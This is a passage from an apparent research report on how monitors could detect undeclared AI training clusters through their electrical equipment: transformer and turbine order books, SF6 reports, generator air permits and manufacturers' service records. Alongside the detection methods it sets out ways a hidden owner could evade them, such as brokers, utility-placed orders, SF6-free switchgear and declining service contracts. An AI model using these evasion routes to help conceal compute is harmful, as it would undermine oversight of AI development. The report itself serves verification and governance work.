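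The reference cluster's transformers, at 150 MVA and 230 kV, are among the easier ones in this range to build. Most of the 130 companies could probably make them, and even more could make 90 MVA units if the owner chose four of those instead. The owner of a gigawatt campus with a 500 kV connection would have fewer suppliers to choose from. So the claim that the industry is concentrated is partly true for the largest and highest-voltage transformers, but not for the ones a 200 MW cluster needs.

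Buyers may also overlook some suppliers because of their own rules. Patrick Tarver, a broker interviewed in POWER's *Transformers in 2026*, says that lesser-known manufacturers can deliver substation transformers of every voltage class in 12 to 14 months. He blames the apparent shortage on utilities' lists of approved vendors. As a broker, he has an obvious interest in saying this, and POWER notes that his claim is difficult to validate. But Power Peak Digest mentions reports that the Chinese manufacturer JSHP has delivered even 765 kV units to the United States in about a year. The owner of an undeclared cluster has no vendor list to follow and could buy directly from companies that most utilities would not consider.

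### What the order books would reveal

The cluster's 450 MVA order is a tiny share of Christoffersen's estimate of world demand, but the share depends a great deal on what the order is compared with:

| Compared with | Total | Reference cluster's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core steel consumed in China, 2024 | 2.38 million tonnes | 0.005% |
| World demand above 10 MVA, 2025 | 2,672 GVA | 0.017% |
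| US demand of 60 MVA and above, 2010 | 127 GVA | 0.35% |
| One average plant's yearly capacity | 11.75 GVA | 3.8% |

The last row comes from dividing Rystad's figure of 4,700 GVA by its count of 400 plants. The three transformers equal about two weeks of output for an average plant at full capacity, so the people at the factory would almost certainly know about them.

Published order books are too coarse to reveal the cluster's order, because companies usually report their backlog as a sum of money. Christoffersen values the 2025 market at $53 billion, or about $20,000 per MVA. Recent European contracts for somewhat smaller units cost up to $35,000 per MVA. At these prices, the cluster's order would be worth $9 million to $16 million. Hitachi Energy's backlog, which also includes other grid equipment, passed $30 billion in 2024. Even at $16 million, the order would be about 0.05% of that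 backlog.

A monitor would learn far more from the individual contracts, which would list the rating, the voltages, the number of units, the delivery date and the buyer. But the technical details would rarely identify a data center. American wind and solar farms commonly collect their power at 34.5 kV and step it up to the voltage of the transmission line, so one of them could easily order the same 150 MVA transformer for 230 kV and 34.5 kV as the cluster.

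The buyer's name on a transformer order identifies the data center's owner only if the owner placed the order. Some data center companies buy their own transformers, and the IEA notes that the American manufacturer Virginia Transformer won several data center contracts for delivery in 2026 and 2027. But in many cases a utility owns the substation that serves a large customer, so it orders the transformers itself. The manufacturer then sees only an order from a regular buyer. The customer's name is in the utility's files, on the grid connection application and the power supply contract.

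Bulk purchasing makes the end user even harder to see. Under a framework agreement, a utility commits to buying equipment from one supplier for several years. The IEA reports that buyers are extending these agreements to larger equipment, typically for up to five years. Hitachi Energy has an eight-year agreement with Sweden's grid operator, with deliveries from 2027 to 2032. Buyers in Europe and the United States also reserve factory slots. A utility with such arrangements can decide late which substation gets which transformer, or change its mind. The manufacturer's early records may therefore list the wrong destination or none.

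A government that controls its national grid company could hide the purchase among ordinary ones. In 2012, one manufacturer estimated American demand at 400 to 600 large power transformers a year, so three more would have added less than 1%. A smaller country's grid company buys fewer, but it could call the three units spares or replacements for old equipment.

A private owner could get similar cover by ordering through a broker or a construction contractor. Tarver typically adds 12% to 15% to the factory price. On the cluster's order, that would come to $2.4 million at most, or 0.1% of the $2.4 billion the site costs before any servers.

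If a utility might be helping to hide a cluster, a monitor would need to compare the serial numbers of the transformers that manufacturers shipped to it with the transformers it can show an inspector. This accounting fails for the world as a whole, but a single utility has few enough transformers to check. A utility that received 40 large transformers should be able to say where all 40 are. If it is helping to hide a cluster, it has to leave some out or admit to a substation that has no obvious purpose. Three 150 MVA transformers can serve a small city, so if an inspector finds them at a new substation with no town, factory or declared data center nearby, the next step is to trace the cables to whatever they supply.

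## Switchgear and backup generators

Cables run from the main transformers to the cluster's medium-voltage switchgear. High-voltage breakers are on the other side of the transformers, where the power line arrives. Fewer companies make these breakers than make medium-voltage switchgear, and far fewer kinds of customer buy them.

### Breakers and cabinets

When a breaker opens, current keeps flowing through an electric arc between the contacts until the breaker puts the arc out. Arcs are harder to put out at higher voltages, so a 230 kV breaker is a large machine that usually stands outdoors in a substation. The reference cluster would need about five of them, because it has three transformers and perhaps two incoming lines, and a common layout joins these in a ring with one breaker for each.

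Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, GE Vernova and several Asian companies make breakers of this size and sell them mainly to grid companies. If a utility orders the cluster's transformers, it will probably order the breakers too, and the breaker manufacturer will not see the owner's name either.

Medium-voltage switchgear, which Siemens Energy classes as up to 52 kV, is a row of steel cabinets bolted together, most containing a breaker or switch. ABB, Eaton, Schneider Electric and many smaller companies make it. Engineers choose standard cabinets from a catalogue, and the manufacturer wires them for the site. Hospitals, factories and solar farms choose from the same catalogues. *Solving the Gridlock*, by the American energy research group RMI, attributes the rising demand for grid equipment to data centers, new factories, electric transport, heating, new power plants and the replacement of old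 equipment.

One of the cluster's four sets of 34.5 kV switchgear is a spare. A solar farm would be unlikely to buy a spare, but a chip plant might, so the order would help rule out some buyers without showing that the equipment is for a data center. The order's size would also attract little attention when some suppliers have sold their output through 2028, as The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* reports.

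### Reports about SF6

Some governments collect records of switchgear that contains sulfur hexafluoride (SF6), a trace that most other electrical equipment doesn't leave. Many high-voltage breakers and some medium-voltage cabinets contain this gas, which insulates well and puts out arcs quickly. According to ABB's *Preparing for the 2026 SF6 Transition*, it makes switchgear compact and reliable. Governments regulate SF6 because it is a potent greenhouse gas. The German environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, reports that a kilogram warms the climate as much as 24,300 kilograms of carbon dioxide.

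The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) collects yearly reports from power companies under *Subpart DD*, which defines the reporting "facility" as a whole power system, ending where the customer receives the electricity. A data center's own switchgear lies beyond that point, so it isn't counted. Breakers in a substation owned by the utility are counted, but the *Subpart DD Information Sheet* lists only totals, such as pounds of gas, pieces of new and retired equipment, miles of line and the states where the system lies. The cluster's five breakers would add five to the count of new equipment, but the report wouldn't include their address.

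A site that already reports other greenhouse gases, perhaps from its own power plant, may have to add SF6. The federal rule, which CustomsMobile reprints, requires this only if estimated leakage reaches the equivalent of 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and it assumes that 10% of the gas leaks annually:

25,000 ÷ (0.10 × 24,300) = about 10 tonnes of SF6

Five breakers holding a generous 200 kg each would contain one tonne of gas. Even these limited reports may soon end, because EPA proposed in September 2025 to stop collecting data from 46 source categories. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) then moved the next deadline from March to October 30, 2026. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond notes in *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* that the agency had not yet finalized the repeal.

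California's rule would reveal much more. According to the California Air Resources Board's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023), it covers every owner, utility or not, with no minimum size. Trinity Consultants' *Navigating California's Gas Insulated Equipment Regulations* (2026) gives data centers as an example. Owners must report every device that uses the gas, including those not yet switched on. According to DILO, which sells gas-handling equipment, the inventory includes each unit's serial number, type and location. The regulation, as published in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, also requires the owner's name and headquarters address, and a signature under penalty of perjury.

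These reports go to the state agency, so a foreign monitor would need its help. They can also come late, because owners report by June 1 for the previous calendar year. A breaker that arrives in January may not appear for 17 months. Exemption requests can come much earlier. California is phasing out new SF6 equipment between 2025 and 2033, and an owner who still wants some must request an exemption before acquiring it. A request for several devices must include the number of devices and a list of where the owner would install them, according to Justia. EPA's *State and Regional Regulations Related to SF6 Emissions from Electric Transmission* describes a similar phase-out in New York starting in 2027.

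The European Union restricts the gas more than it tracks the equipment. According to the *FAQ on switchgear as regulated by the F-gas Regulation (EU) 2024/573* (2025), fluorinated gases have been banned in new switchgear up to 24 kV since January 2026, and the ban extends to 34.5 kV equipment in 2030. From 2032, new breakers above 145 kV may use only gases that warm the climate less than carbon dioxide does. The medium-voltage bans also apply to private company networks.

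European owners must notify the national authority of a switchgear purchase only if they use certain exemptions, such as the one for cases where no manufacturer has offered equipment that meets the rules. They must do so by the time the switchgear goes into operation, and keep the documents for five years. The documents would probably include the tender, which would show the equipment's rating and the bidders.

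An owner can stay out of all SF6 records by buying switchgear that uses air insulation and vacuum breakers, which is easy at medium voltage and increasingly possible at high voltage. SF6 bans also lead honest buyers to choose this equipment, so the records will cover less new switchgear every year.

### How many generators

The reference cluster could have anywhere from about ten backup generators to 84, and a count near the upper end is distinctive. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at EPA, told Floodlight that regulators designed one of Texas's simplified air permits for operators who wanted one backup generator, or perhaps three. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners* found that at least 38 data centers in the state had received simplified permits since 2024, covering more than 2,100 diesel generators, or about 55 per site. Few other buildings need that many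 large generators, because a hospital or factory usually has a much smaller load to protect.

The generators' layout is also easy to recognise from the air, with identical machines in rows on concrete pads, usually close to the halls they serve. The news outlet Hunterbrook Media located a row of generators that a supplier had shown on LinkedIn without naming the site. It compared the pads, walls and tree lines in the pictures with those at more than 20 Texas data centers and found a match in Houston.

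A full set of generators would also be a noticeable order. The chief executive of Generac, an American manufacturer, puts the yearly market for large generators at $15 billion. Assuming a 3 MW unit costs $1.5 million, 84 of them would cost $126 million, or 0.8% of that market. The cluster's main transformers would be only 0.017% of their market.

Owners of backup generators need air permits because they run the engines regularly to test them, and diesel exhaust contains nitrogen oxides. A regulator needs details of each engine to estimate the pollution, so a permit file can list every engine's maker, rating and emission class. The pollution totals are less informative, since an owner can lower them by promising to run the engines for fewer hours. More than half of the data centers in Floodlight's survey gave estimates just below the level that triggers a public review. One, near San Antonio,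 received permission to emit 99.8 tons a year, where the threshold was 100.

Permit applications can also show who is behind a shell company. *The Machine That Builds the Machine*, from the newsletter infrastructureresearch, describes a company formed in March 2026 with a rented mailbox as its address. Six weeks later, the company applied for a permit to generate power in Pecos County, Texas, and the contact on the application had an e-mail address at the AI company Poolside.

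### The Abilene permit

Hunterbrook Media's *Buried in Stargate's Permits* shows how much a permit can add to what is known about a site. It examines OpenAI's campus at Abilene, which the developer Crusoe is building as part of the Stargate project, and relies mainly on a January 2026 operating permit from the Texas environmental regulator. Pages 42 and 43 list 28 emergency generators under the name Baudouin, a French engine brand owned by the Chinese group Weichai. Each is rated at 2.8 MW, for a total of about 78 MW. With 34 Caterpillar units, the site had permission for 62 generators and roughly 170 MW.

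The machines do not seem to have been there yet:

| Date | Evidence | Backup generators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About September 2025 | Hunterbrook's first drone flight | None visible, though gas turbines were on site |
| January 2026 | Air permit | 62 listed, with makers |
| February 19, 2026 | Second set of drone images | The area marked for them in the plans is empty |
| Later in 2026 | The Texas Tribune | All 62 built |

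The permit gave the number and make of the generators at least a month before they could have appeared in aerial images. Images might never have revealed the engine brand, since an enclosure usually hides the engine.

The supplier's identity is less certain than the article's headline suggests. Baudouin makes engines, which another company has to build into complete generators. Trade data showed that Baudouin and Weichai had shipped engines and parts to the United States, but no complete generators for data centers. Hunterbrook found only two companies that sold Baudouin-powered generators to American data centers: Generac and IGSA Power, a smaller Mexican manufacturer. Generac's range runs from 2.25 to 3.25 MW, which fits the permit, although its closest model is rated at 2.75 MW and has a different emission class.

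The most direct evidence about Abilene points to IGSA, although the article presents Generac as the likely winner from the wider Stargate project. When a reporter called IGSA's office in Laredo, a representative recognised Crusoe's name and connected an order with "Abilene DC3, DC4, DC8". The company on the permit has a similar name, Abilene DC 1, LLC. Hunterbrook concluded that IGSA might be supplying at least some of the 28 units. Hunterbrook's affiliated investment fund held Generac shares, so it stood to gain from a story that favoured Generac.

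A monitor with legal powers could have settled the matter by asking both companies, but only because so few firms sell the engine. The 34 Caterpillar units could have come through many more dealers, and the article does not trace them.

Hunterbrook also knew where to look, because the Abilene site was heavily publicised. Finding an undeclared cluster would require searching every permit in a region for large groups of generators, then checking which of those sites had not been declared. Floodlight's survey comes closer to this and suggests that such a search is feasible where permit files are public.

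### Places with no public permits

Even in Texas, where the permit files are public, people may not notice a project. The simplified permits require no public notice, and a woman who lives about 500 yards from the Abilene power plant told Floodlight she learned of the project only after construction began. The files can also understate a site's size. A year after getting permission for ten turbines and 62 generators, Abilene's developers applied for 41 more turbines and 18 generators.

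Some equipment has no permit. In *'A different set of rules'*, Floodlight reports that its thermal drone images showed xAI running more than a dozen gas turbines without permits in Southaven, Mississippi. State regulators maintained that turbines on trailers did not need permits.

In a country that keeps permits secret, a monitor would not have the kind of document that started Hunterbrook's inquiry. Satellite images could still show rows of generators, but only after delivery, and without the engine brand the monitor could not narrow down which suppliers to question. The monitor would have to start from the manufacturers' sales records instead. Caterpillar, Cummins and Rolls-Royce are among the biggest makers, and they would know about a direct order for 84 machines, but they might not know the destination if several dealers split the order. Governments could agree to open their permit files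 to inspectors, but that would not help if a government never issued a permit for its own secret site.

### Sites that accept interruptions

A training run can save its progress and resume after a power cut, so its owner may decide that full backup is not worth the money. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* gives the campus a planned capacity of about 1.2 GW, so the 170 MW of diesel generators would cover only 14% of it. Andrew Chien, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, told Hunterbrook that a gigawatt of computers would normally have a gigawatt of backup. He thought the owners might be willing to accept outages, or might have failed to get enough generators.

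At the same proportion, the reference cluster would have 35 MW of backup, or 13 generators of 2.8 MW each. At the price assumed above, they would cost about $20 million, or 0.13% of the yearly market. A large hospital campus could plausibly buy that many, so the order would no longer stand out.

Abilene's first 200 MW, about the size of the reference cluster, began drawing power in September 2025. The drone images suggest that it then ran for about five months without any of the 62 generators. It had the gas turbines, which Crusoe describes as backup, though their permit allows continuous use. Anyone searching only for rows of diesel generators during those months would have missed a working AI site.

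Regulation may not force such owners to buy more generators. Texas now requires new sites that draw 75 MW or more from the grid to be ready to cut their load or switch to their own generators in an emergency, and a training cluster can cut its load by pausing training.

A large set of generators is good evidence of a data center but poor evidence of an AI training cluster. Cloud companies that serve banks and hospitals have more reason to buy full backup power than someone training a model in secret. Once an analyst knows that a site is a data center, finding 84 generators there should slightly lower the odds that it is a training cluster.

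## Heavy-duty gas turbines

A cluster that can pause its training needs few backup generators, but it still needs a main power supply. If the local grid cannot spare 250 MW, the owner can build a power station on the site. One or two heavy-duty gas turbines, the large stationary machines that power companies use, could supply the cluster. GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan make most of these turbines, so a monitor would have far fewer manufacturers' order books to check than for large power transformers.

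### Why so few companies make them

A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and lets the hot gas expand through rows of blades on a shaft. The shaft drives both the compressor and a generator. Hotter gas makes the machine more efficient, and in the newest large models the gas reaches the first blades at about 1,600 °C. The nickel alloys in those blades melt at roughly 1,300 to 1,400 °C, so cooler air flows through narrow channels inside the blades and a ceramic coating keeps out some of the heat.

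The shaft turns 3,000 or 3,600 times a minute, depending on the grid's frequency, and this rotation pulls on each blade with a force of many tons. Hot metal under that load slowly stretches, and the boundaries between its crystals are weak points. Foundries therefore cast the most exposed blades as single crystals, or with all the crystals running lengthwise, and must form the cooling channels in the same casting.

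Few foundries can cast the large blades that a heavy-duty turbine needs. Two American companies, Howmet Aerospace and Precision Castparts, are the leading suppliers. They also cast blades for aircraft engines, so turbine makers compete with the aviation industry for their output. The rotor's heavy discs are another bottleneck. A hidden flaw could make a disc burst at full speed, and only a handful of forges, such as Japan Steel Works, can reliably make the largest ones.

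A blade is easier to trace than transformer steel because it fits only one family of turbines. But the foundry, like a steelmaker, would not normally know the final site. Blade orders would be more useful for detecting attempts to build or repair turbines without the original maker.

A newcomer also needs repair crews, stocks of parts and machines that have already run for years, because banks are reluctant to finance a power station around an unproven turbine. Outside China, the best-known makers after the big three are Italy's Ansaldo Energia and South Korea's Doosan Enerbility. The current shortage is helping them. *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ansaldo is coming back to the United States while the three leaders expand their factories. A monitor who made arrangements with only the big three would have to keep adding other makers.

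### From reservation to running plant

Many purchases now begin with a slot reservation, in which the buyer pays for a claim on future factory capacity. The buyer may not have chosen a site yet, so the manufacturer may know little more than who paid, roughly what size of turbine they want and the year they want it.

In the firm contract, the maker guarantees an output that depends on the site's altitude and temperature, because a turbine produces less power in thin or hot air. The maker also has to know the fuel, the grid frequency and the local pollution limits. The order then stays in the backlog until the maker ships the turbine. At the site, the maker's engineers usually help with commissioning, which involves starting the machine, connecting its generator to the load and testing whether it meets the guarantee. This can take months, so a turbine that has left the backlog may not be producing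 any power yet.

The largest published figure, 116 GW of gas equipment at the end of June 2026, combines reservations with contracts (GE Vernova, 2026). In the latest available split, from three months earlier, reservations made up 56 GW of a total of about 100 GW (MarketBeat, *GE Vernova Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). In December 2025, GE Vernova (2025) expected to end the year with about 80 GW, split roughly evenly between reservations and contracts. Most of the growth in early 2026 therefore came from reservations, the stage at which the maker is least likely to know where the turbines will be installed.

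### The latest figures

Jaffe (2026), in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*, compares the three makers in mid-2026:

| Maker | Total | What it counts | Signed in the latest quarter | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GE Vernova | 116 GW | Orders and slot reservations | 20 GW | 20 GW a year from the third quarter of 2026 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | Apparently orders only | 15 GW | 15 to 16 GW in 2026 |
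| Mitsubishi | 35 GW | Orders for large machines | 10 machines | To double from the 2024 level |

Jaffe describes Siemens Energy's 69 GW as a backlog of orders and does not mention reservations. Jaffe also gives Mitsubishi's backlog as 32 GW, up from 23 GW in 2025, without explaining the difference. *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW* (Penrod, 2026) supports the higher figure.

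If the three totals were comparable, GE Vernova would have 53% of the combined 220 GW, Siemens Energy 31% and Mitsubishi 16%. But GE Vernova's total includes reservations. If these were still 56% of its total in June, it had about 51 GW of firm orders. With the reservations excluded, Siemens Energy would lead with about 45% of the three makers' orders, GE Vernova would have a third, and Mitsubishi would have the rest. These are only rough market shares, because they leave out the smaller makers and the totals don't all cover the same sizes of machine.

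The companies' autumn results show that demand was still rising, though most of the figures are in money rather than gigawatts. GE Vernova took $29.3 billion of orders in the third quarter, 96% more than a year earlier, according to the German financial site FinanzNachrichten (*GE Vernova*, 2026). Its total backlog grew by $20 billion, to about $196 billion. Siemens Energy's backlog was €164 billion at the end of its financial year, according to *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035* (Penrod, 2026). These sums include grid equipment and servicing, so they cannot be converted into a number of turbines.

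GE Vernova's turbine orders may be slowing. In July it expected to have at least 125 GW under contract or reserved by the end of 2026. That would be a rise of 9 GW in six months, after a rise of 16 GW in the second quarter alone. A November headline from the market research firm Industrial Info Resources, *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders*, is consistent with this. Even so, the total has grown quickly since mid-2025, when it was 55 GW (GE Vernova, 2025).

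### Which orders are for data centers

The most specific estimate of the hyperscalers' share is more than a year old. According to Particle News's summary of GE Vernova's results from October 2025, GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, said that hyperscalers (the giant cloud companies) held about a third of the paid reservations. If that share still applied to the 56 GW reserved in March 2026, hyperscalers had reserved about 19 GW, enough for 75 reference clusters.

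The true share for data centers could be higher, because this one probably counts only reservations that hyperscalers made themselves. If a utility orders turbines because data centers are moving into its area, the maker still records the buyer as a utility. A developer may order a turbine for a campus before finding a tenant, and a trader may reserve a slot in the hope of reselling it. The maker can ask what the power is for, but the buyer may not know yet or may not answer truthfully. A maker also has some reason to emphasise data centers to investors, who are keen on AI.

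Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi have disclosed less information. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, said in August that a lot of capacity had gone to data centers and the United States, and that many other buyers had postponed their decisions. Penrod reports that by November the company's executives were also stressing demand from other industries. Jaffe lists Mitsubishi's ten new orders by country, with four for the United States and six for Japan.

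GE Vernova also publishes a figure for data center orders, which is easy to mistake for turbine sales. It received over $5 billion of these orders in the first half of 2026, more than twice as much as in all of 2025, but they were for electrical equipment such as transformers and switchgear. Data centers accounted for 10% of sales at Prolec, its transformer business, in 2024 and nearly 20% in 2025, according to Utility Dive's *Prolec Acquisition*.

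None of these shares would help a monitor find an undeclared cluster, since they describe customers who are willing to be counted. Mitsubishi's breakdown by country might be more useful, because a monitor could compare six Japanese orders with the power stations that Japanese companies have announced and see whether any order matched no announced station.

### Finding 250 MW in the order books

The reference cluster's facility load is small compared with any maker's backlog, but less so compared with a year's output:

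| Compared with | Total | Share for 250 MW |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GE Vernova's orders and reservations | 116 GW | 0.22% |
| Siemens Energy's backlog | 69 GW | 0.36% |
| Mitsubishi's backlog of large machines | 35 GW | 0.71% |
| GE Vernova's yearly output | 20 GW | 1.25% |
| Siemens Energy's deliveries in 2026 | about 15.5 GW | 1.6% |

A site that relied entirely on its own turbines would need more than 250 MW, because every turbine has to stop for maintenance. With three 125 MW machines, one could stop while the other two carried the load. That order would be 375 MW, or about a week of GE Vernova's output.

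No one could find such an order in the published totals. GE Vernova started the second quarter of 2026 with 100 GW under contract, signed 20 GW and shipped 3 GW, which should have left 117 GW, but it reported 116 GW. The 1 GW difference is probably due to rounding, and it is four times the reference cluster's load.

Individual orders are much more promising because there are so few of them. If every machine were 250 MW, GE Vernova and Siemens Energy together would deliver about 140 a year. At ten orders a quarter, Mitsubishi would add about 40. The real number is higher because some of these machines are smaller, so 200 large turbines a year is a reasonable guess.

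If one of the 200 turbines were for an undeclared cluster, each order flagged by the address check would have about an 8% chance of being the right one, compared with 0.9% in the transformer example. A monitor with access to the makers' records might not need the check, since 200 turbines are few enough to trace individually.

After tracing a turbine, the monitor also has to find out who uses its electricity. Most large turbines go to power stations, so a power station at the stated address looks ordinary even if it supplies an undeclared cluster.

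### What the maker knows

Outsiders can learn a lot about openly planned power stations. Industrial Info Resources tracks more than $55 billion worth of projects involving GE Vernova, including over $15 billion in the United States and Canada. A project that its owner keeps quiet may never enter such a database, but the turbine maker still needs technical details to fill the order.

| Subject | What the public may see | What the maker usually knows |
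| --- | --- | --- |
| Site | Permits, announcements, satellite images | The address in the contract, and the real site if its engineers go there |
| Fuel | Pipeline plans and air permits | The type and pressure of the gas |
| Grid connection | Applications to the grid operator, in some countries | Whether the turbine has to run without a grid |
| Service | Occasional announcements | Running hours, repairs and parts, if it has the contract |
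| Operation | Heat or exhaust in some images | Live sensor readings, if the owner allows a connection |

The grid connection may be the most revealing item. A turbine that runs alone has to follow its load from moment to moment, without the hundreds of other generators that share changes in demand on a large grid, so the maker has to set up its controls for that. AI training makes this harder because thousands of chips switch between calculating and exchanging data at the same time, so their power use rises and falls together. An owner who wanted to supply a cluster directly would have to tell the maker about these swings or install batteries to smooth them out.

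A large turbine with no grid connection must have a large electricity user nearby. That user could be a gas export terminal or a smelter rather than an AI cluster, but an inspector would have only one site to check.

A running turbine's sensors record how much power the generator delivers. Parshall had to look for the pulse of AI training among all the other activity on a power line, but the sensors on a turbine that supplied only the cluster would record little besides the cluster's load. Batteries could flatten the pulse, but the owner would still have to explain a large, steady load.

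Turbine makers have a commercial reason to keep track of their machines after delivery. S&P Global describes GE Vernova's power division as built on gas turbines and long-term service agreements. According to *GE Vernova Inc. (GEV) Presents at Bank of America Global Industrials Conference* (2026), a summary of a talk to investors, services make up about two-thirds of the power business and the company has an $85 billion backlog of service work. Under a typical agreement, the maker plans inspections, supplies new blades and monitors sensor data for early signs of a fault. Transformer and switchgear manufacturers don't normally follow their equipment this closely after delivery.

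However, the maker can be wrong about where its turbines are installed. Siemens delivered four turbines in 2016 for a power station at Taman, in southern Russia. In July 2017 it announced that its customer had moved at least two of them to Crimea, in breach of the contract and despite European sanctions. Siemens said it had learned this from reliable sources, so it did not find out through its own checks. An address in an order book therefore records only where the buyer said the turbine would go, and confirming the location requires someone to see the turbine there.

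An owner could also refuse a service agreement and keep the sensors offline. Hot-section blades wear out, but on many large models the first major replacement comes after about 25,000 to 32,000 hours, or roughly three to four years of continuous running. The training run in Parshall's example lasted two years. An owner who bought a few spare parts with the turbine might finish several runs before needing the maker again. Refusing service would be unusual enough to make the maker curious, and a fault could still force the owner to ask for help, but neither is certain to happen in time.

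Turbine makers are probably better placed than any transformer or switchgear supplier to notice a cluster that runs on its own large turbines. They sell few machines, need to know how each will run, and often stay in contact with the buyer for decades. They know least at the reservation stage and most after the contract is signed, so a monitor would have to ask them again as each order progressed.

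### Clusters that buy no large turbine

Most data centers take their power from the grid, and a cluster that does so may not require a turbine order. In a country with a peak demand of 50 GW, the reference cluster would add 0.5%, which existing power stations could often cover. A state could also give the cluster the output of an old coal or nuclear plant, or the grid connection of a closed smelter.

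Waiting times give an owner another reason to avoid large turbines. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, reports that the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, and Jaffe puts Siemens Energy's waiting time at about three years. An owner who wants to train a model sooner could buy another customer's reservation if the manufacturer agrees. Smaller turbines, including those derived from aircraft engines, may be easier to get, and a Chinese owner could buy from domestic manufacturers.

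An owner who knows that the three makers share their records will choose one of these routes. Checking large turbine orders would then catch only careless owners, but it would also deprive more careful owners of a convenient source of power. Losing that source matters most where the grid is short of electricity and a secret 250 MW connection would be hard to arrange.

Even if the grid has enough power for a cluster, the cluster might still lead indirectly to a turbine order. As demand grows, the utility may build another power station and order a turbine in its own name for a real site. The maker could then answer all of a monitor's questions truthfully without mentioning a data center, because the turbine would be supplying the grid.

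## Gas engines, small turbines, fuel cells and batteries

Checking orders for heavy-duty turbines would miss nearly all the American data centers that plan to generate their own power. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid* reports that only one of the 59 such projects tracked by the energy-data firm Cleanview plans to use heavy-duty turbines on site. The others rely mostly on large numbers of smaller machines because these arrive sooner.

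Small units also make a site more reliable. If a site's only turbine stops, its computers stop too, but a site with 125 engines can lose one or two without trouble. The generators run in parallel. Each one's controls match its voltage and timing to the others before it connects to the shared switchgear, and a central controller then divides the load among them. The owner can start the first halls on the first few generators and add the rest as they arrive.

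### What each kind can supply

Reciprocating gas engines burn gas in cylinders, as a car engine does. Caterpillar's main models for data centers produce about 2 MW each, and INNIO Jenbacher's produce 3.3 or 4.5 MW. In January 2026 the developer of a campus in West Virginia ordered 2 GW of Caterpillar engines, roughly a thousand machines, for delivery between September 2026 and August 2027. Thomas notes that nobody has yet run these engines at that scale.

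Aircraft-derived turbines are versions of jet engines that drive generators. They are much lighter than heavy-duty turbines, and some come on trailers. GE Vernova says it can install one such model, the TM2500, in 14 days. Demand is strong enough that Boom Supersonic, which is developing a passenger aircraft and had never sold a power product, received a $1.25 billion order for 29 turbines.

Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Bloom Energy, the leading maker, agreed in May 2026 to supply the cloud company Nebius with 328 MW of fuel cells. About 250 MW of that is guaranteed output, about the same as the reference cluster's facility load.

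Batteries only store electricity, but a site with its own generators may need them to smooth the swings in load during AI training. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) reports that these swings can reach thousands of watts per server within milliseconds, whereas even Caterpillar's fast engines take about seven seconds to reach full load from zero. Batteries can also carry the site through an outage. Tesla's containers at a planned Meta site in Ohio would last two hours at full power, and the type the paper models would last four.

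| Kind | Unit size | Units for 250 MW, without spares | Main makers | Yearly output, or nearest figure | Delivery | Other buyers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gas engines | 2 to 4.5 MW | 56 to 125 | Caterpillar, INNIO Jenbacher | At least 2 GW from Caterpillar, judging by the West Virginia schedule | 8 to 19 months for that order | Factories, hospitals, oil and gas fields |
| Aircraft-derived turbines | 34 to 50 MW | 5 to 8 | GE Vernova, ProEnergy | Boom aims for 4 GW by 2030 | Just over a year at best from Boom, after 2028 for some established makers | Power companies, oil and gas companies |
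| Trailer-mounted turbines | 13 to 35 MW | 8 to 20 | GE Vernova, Solar Turbines | Over 350 TM2500s shipped to date | About two weeks to install one that is available | Utilities, emergency power suppliers, oil fields |
| Fuel cells | About 0.3 MW | About 1,100, for 328 MW installed | Bloom Energy | 1 GW, with 2 GW planned by the end of 2026 | About 7 months planned for Nebius | Utilities, factories, large shops |
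| Batteries | 1.25 to 1.9 MW | 130 to 200 | Tesla and many others | About 47 GWh from Tesla in 2025 | 324 MW within a year at xAI's Memphis site | Grid companies, solar farms |

The engine range leaves out some smaller models. Meta's site in El Paso, Texas, will use 813 generators of 450 kW each, and the reference cluster would need 556 generators of that size.

Battery purchases alone are weak evidence, because grid companies and solar farms buy so many. The reference cluster's 130 Tesla containers would hold about 500 MWh, or 1% of what Tesla delivered in 2025. A large battery beside a gas plant that has no grid connection is more unusual, since few customers other than AI clusters have a load that swings so quickly. But batteries can also replace diesel backup, which S&P Global (2026) lists as one of five data center uses, so a site with many batteries may have even fewer backup generators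 to find.

### How many data centers do this

The first edition of Cleanview's survey, *Bypassing the Grid*, found in February 2026 that 46 American data centers planned to build their own power supply. They totaled 56 GW, about 30% of all planned data center capacity in the country. By mid-2026 the total had grown to about 90 GW, but its share had fallen to somewhere above 25% because other planned capacity had grown faster.

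Cleanview's researchers reviewed hundreds of permits, company filings, utility filings and press releases. They tried to trace the equipment for each project and used high-resolution satellite images to check whether its power plant was under construction. Air permits were especially useful. In February they could identify specific equipment deals at about two-thirds of the projects. About three-quarters of the equipment they identified ran on natural gas, though most of the press releases also mentioned renewables.

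The 30% is a share of what developers plan, and much of that may never be built. Developers often propose several sites and intend to build only one. Of the 90 GW on the mid-2026 list, 60% had only been announced or was in early planning, and only about 2 GW was running. Thomas expects between 5 and 13 GW to be running by the end of 2027.

An outside firm could trace much of the equipment to its makers, which is encouraging for a monitor. Cleanview's market-share figures imply that it knew the maker of about 27 GW of equipment, three-quarters of the 36 GW that had at least a permit. But its survey starts from documents that developers filed or published, so it cannot show how many self-powered sites have no such documents. An undeclared cluster could well be one of those sites.

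### Colossus in Memphis

About three-quarters of the capacity that Cleanview found running belonged to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. On June 5, 2024, the Memphis chamber of commerce announced that xAI would build the world's largest supercomputer in the city. xAI had looked for an empty factory because a new building could take up to two years, and had found a former Electrolux plant.

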